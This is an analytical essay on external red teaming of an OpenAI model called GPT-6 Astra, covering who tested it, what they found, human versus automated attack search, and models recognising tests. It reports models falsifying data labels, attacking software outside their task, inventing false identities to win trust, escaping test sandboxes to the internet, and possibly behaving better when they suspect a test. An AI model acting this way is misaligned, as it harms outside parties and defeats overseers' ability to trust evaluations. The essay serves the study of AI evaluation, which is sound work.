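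Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how many hours the testers spent or how many attempts failed, and they presumably chose the case studies because they were instructive. So the paper is good evidence of what expert testers can find, but not of how often they find it.

### OpenAI's hired experts

OpenAI picks outside testers to suit the model. For GPT-4 it gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misinformation and bias. If the aim is to discover new risks, testers often get open-ended instructions. Otherwise they may get a list of topics, a description of the attacker to imitate and a set format for reports.

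The way testers access the model also affects what they find. They can run scripts through an API, or use the consumer product to see what users will see. Testers record the exchange, the kind of problem, how serious they think it is, and why.

Expert testers of DALL-E 3 found gaps in its protections against misleading, sexual and self-harm images. OpenAI then had GPT-4 write many more prompts like theirs, and used the enlarged set to check that the system refused such requests or rewrote them safely. This turns a few weeks of expert work into a test that the company can rerun with little effort, though it mostly covers the kinds of failure that the experts had already found.

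Ahmad and colleagues note that early access to a model may give outside experts an unfair advantage in their research or business. They also warn that reading harmful material can injure testers psychologically, and recommend fair pay and mental health support. Microsoft tries to let its staff step away from disturbing material when they need to.

### Who tested GPT-6 Astra

Several groups tested Astra before its release. Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage, and SecureBio covered biology. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied whether the model would stay within the limits of its task. Irregular, a security company, measured its hacking ability. Gray Swan, which runs the prompt-injection contests, tested whether instructions hidden in outside material could mislead it. Four private firms that OpenAI doesn't name looked for jailbreaks, as did OpenAI's own red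 team.

| Tester | Time reported | Access | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's red team | About 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of the automated work | The model's written reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies | New jailbreaks that produced help with developing cyberattacks |
| Four private firms | None | A test connection that showed which safeguard had blocked a request | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |
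| Apollo Research | Three days | A near-final version, with its reasoning visible for two days | False data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task |
| AISI | "Limited", with no figure | The model's reasoning, in simulated surroundings | Attacks on outside software in 60 of 499 runs |
| SecureBio | None | Versions with and without safeguards | The safeguarded version refused 83 per cent of the requests it should have refused |
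| Irregular | None | Test environments without public internet access | 86 of 226 hacking challenges solved, but no fully protected target broken |
| Gray Swan | None | A version with safeguards | Hidden instructions worked within 15 attempts in 8.5 per cent of cases |

Apollo's three days is the only figure given for an outside tester's time. The four firms used both people and programs, and had worked with OpenAI on earlier models. They had better access than ordinary users, and it's reassuring that they found nothing serious. But OpenAI doesn't report how many people took part, how long they worked or how many attempts they made, so readers can't tell how thoroughly the firms searched.

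Because of Astra's results on hacking tests, OpenAI placed it at the Critical level, the highest in its safety framework, and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI also added protections against new jailbreaks it found in its own searches. It doesn't link any change in the release to an outside group's findings.

AISI's result looks the most worrying. Its testers gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 12 per cent of runs, Astra attacked outside software that wasn't part of the exercise. In some, it invented false identities or made useful contributions to a project to win its developers' trust. All of this took place in a simulation. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, the rate fell to 2 in 500, but users often forget to spell out what a model mustn't do.

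Anthropic's system cards also report on external red teaming of its agents and on a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for successful attacks. But Anthropic's figures are hard to compare with OpenAI's. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's reported 96 per cent success rate in blocking hidden-instruction attacks on agents that use tools with OpenAI's score of 0.86 for how two of its 2025 models handled conflicting instructions. The article acknowledges that these are different measures of different attacks.

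### People and programs against the same models

Bullwinkel and colleagues, testers at Microsoft, use software to write attacks and score the answers, but they argue that people are still essential. They think people have to decide which risks matter, combine weaknesses in different parts of a product, and recognise harms that nobody has defined yet. They also think a person has to judge how an answer would come across to someone from another culture or someone in distress.

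The opposing view is that programs now search faster and more widely than any staff could. OpenAI's 200,000 GPU-hours equal 1,000 GPUs running nonstop for more than eight days, and that includes only the time spent running Astra, not the programs attacking it. No team of people could make that many attempts before a release.

Direct comparisons give some support to both views. Nasr and colleagues compared people with the program in 29 scenarios. People succeeded in nine where the program failed, and there was no scenario in which only the program succeeded, but the people were a large crowd and the program had a single run. On the platform that Mulla and colleagues studied, users who automated some of their work did better than those who worked by hand, but users had chosen their own methods.

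OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker, and in the company's own automated tests the model resisted 99.79 per cent of attempts to mislead it with hidden instructions. If the remaining failures were independent, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed about 3 per cent of the time. Gray Swan's figure for 15 attempts was 8.5 per cent, using 1,810 attacks from its public contests. The two tests used different scenarios, and contestants may have had help from programs, so the gap doesn't measure human ingenuity alone. But it suggests that a model can resist almost all of its developer's own attacks and still do noticeably worse against other people's.

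Comparisons between models need similar caution. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But programs had written those attacks to beat earlier models, so the earlier models were bound to do badly. To make the test fairer to attackers, OpenAI took half of the prompts from a program it hadn't used to train Astra.

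The jailbreak results favour the programs. OpenAI's red team found new jailbreaks, while the four firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria. But the red team could read Astra's reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, and OpenAI doesn't report whether the red team's jailbreaks would have met the same criteria. OpenAI may also have repaired some of them before the firms began. The difference in results shows the value of better access at least as much as the value of automation.

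Programs have a clearer advantage in finding rare failures. Apollo saw false data labels in 0.17 per cent of its runs. A person who read 100 of its runs at random would have had an 84 per cent chance of seeing no false labels.

The strongest evidence for human invention comes from two tests of whether Astra would attack systems outside its task. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company built a test for that kind of behaviour. It gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target nearby that they weren't supposed to touch. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a serious attack on that target 55 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. AISI based its own scenario on cases where models had attacked real open-source projects, and Astra failed it in 60 of 499 runs.

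Running OpenAI's test more times would probably not have exposed this failure, because the test consisted of only two planted services. Somebody had to read about recent incidents and think of a different situation. After AISI's staff had done that, other language models simulated the surroundings, and programs could repeat the scenario hundreds of times.

OpenAI's programs found new kinds of jailbreak as well as variations on old ones, so the claim that invention can't be automated is too strong. Programs search more widely in the sense that they make more attempts, but they still search where somebody has pointed them. For now, hired experts are probably most useful for inventing situations that no test covers yet and for checking whether apparent successes are real.

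### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a Go program, a language model can change its behaviour in response to signs that it is being tested. Current models write out a chain of thought, or working notes, before they answer, and testers can search it for remarks about being tested. Apollo found such remarks in 41 per cent of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and in 51 per cent at the maximum, compared with 28 per cent for the older GPT-5.5 at the high setting.

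This makes good behaviour hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol had falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs of Apollo's task, so Astra's rate was about 200 times lower. Astra may be more honest, or it may have recognised more often that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the model showed so much awareness of testing and Apollo had so little time.

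Suspecting that it is in a simulation can also make a model behave worse. In AISI's scenario, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and it sometimes spotted actual inaccuracies. The result would be much less alarming if Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nothing was real. But AISI points out that models from other developers have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their task. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card.

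One remedy is to build tests from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own employees, removed the last step of each conversation, and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each complete it in a simulated workspace. A monitoring program flagged 34 of Astra's completions for serious misbehaviour and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A language model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose Astra's simulated one 43 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

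Even so, Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6 per cent of these tasks, compared with 0.8 per cent in the original records. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than its predecessor. This makes it less likely that awareness of being tested explains the whole improvement, but it still could, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and OpenAI found that Astra has far more control over what it writes in its reasoning than earlier models.

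An expert who works with a model for months might catch some of what a formal test misses, because most of their requests would come from ordinary work. No published study has tried to measure this.

### Too little time

AISI ran out of time before finishing its work on whether people can reliably monitor Astra's actions. Questions that needed a single answer were quick to run, but the unfinished tests involved long tasks with many steps, which are closer to how people now use these models.

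Three days may be enough to run a prepared set of tests, as Apollo did, but it's very little time to learn how an unfamiliar model behaves and then design new tests based on that. Fan Hui had months with AlphaGo.

Testing between releases eases some of the pressure. In May 2025 AISI started attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI describes this as ongoing work that isn't tied to any one launch. Testers who continue from one model to the next don't have to start over each time. The embedded evaluators that companies promised in September 2026 should have the same advantage if they stay long enough.

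### Testing a version that nobody will use

A developer that wants time for repairs has to let testers in early, when the model is still changing. Ahmad and colleagues set out the choices:

| Version tested | What it reveals | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Before any safety training | Early signs of dangerous abilities | Much of the final model's ability, and all of its protections |
| With some protections | Whether the model itself refuses | Protections in the surrounding system |
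| With nearly all protections | How the model and its safeguards work together | Possibly the company's monitoring and enforcement |
| After release | What users actually get | Any chance to repair it before people use it |

Testers need different versions of a model to answer different questions. SecureBio tested Astra without its usual refusals to find out what the model could do, and with safeguards to find out what it would do for a member of the public. A report that mixed the two sets of results would mislead readers.

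Removing protections also makes a test more dangerous. OpenAI has disclosed that its models reached the public internet during hacking tests run by outside organizations with reduced safeguards. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some protections to measure the model's underlying ability, but Irregular had intended its tests to run offline. Customers don't receive models in these configurations, so the incidents are weak evidence about ordinary use, but they show that the test environment itself can fail.

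On 29 September, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI added a section to Astra's system card about dots, a set of always-on agents powered by the model. The model was the same, but an agent that runs continuously needs its own tests because it can get into situations that a chatbot never does.

### Findings that stay private

Developers have a good reason to hold back some results. Ahmad and colleagues warn that publishing a new jailbreak could help people misuse the model before anyone has fixed the flaw. OpenAI's public account of Astra's safeguards summarizes a longer internal report, which the company used to decide whether the protections were good enough for release.

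Secrecy can also cover results that would not help an attacker. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes a contest that OpenAI opened for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It offered $25,000 to the first person to find a true universal jailbreak, one that works across many forbidden requests. Failure First praises the contest's clear and reproducible winning condition. But entrants had to sign a nondisclosure agreement covering all their prompts, the model's answers and their findings, so the public would have to rely on OpenAI to announce a win.

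In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed the field and found little agreement on what red teaming means. They accept that it can be valuable, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". The Astra card is more specific than that criticism suggests, since it names most of the outside testers and includes results that embarrass OpenAI. It is weakest on the four private firms. OpenAI could publish how many hours they worked, how many attempts they made and how many lesser jailbreaks they found without helping attackers.
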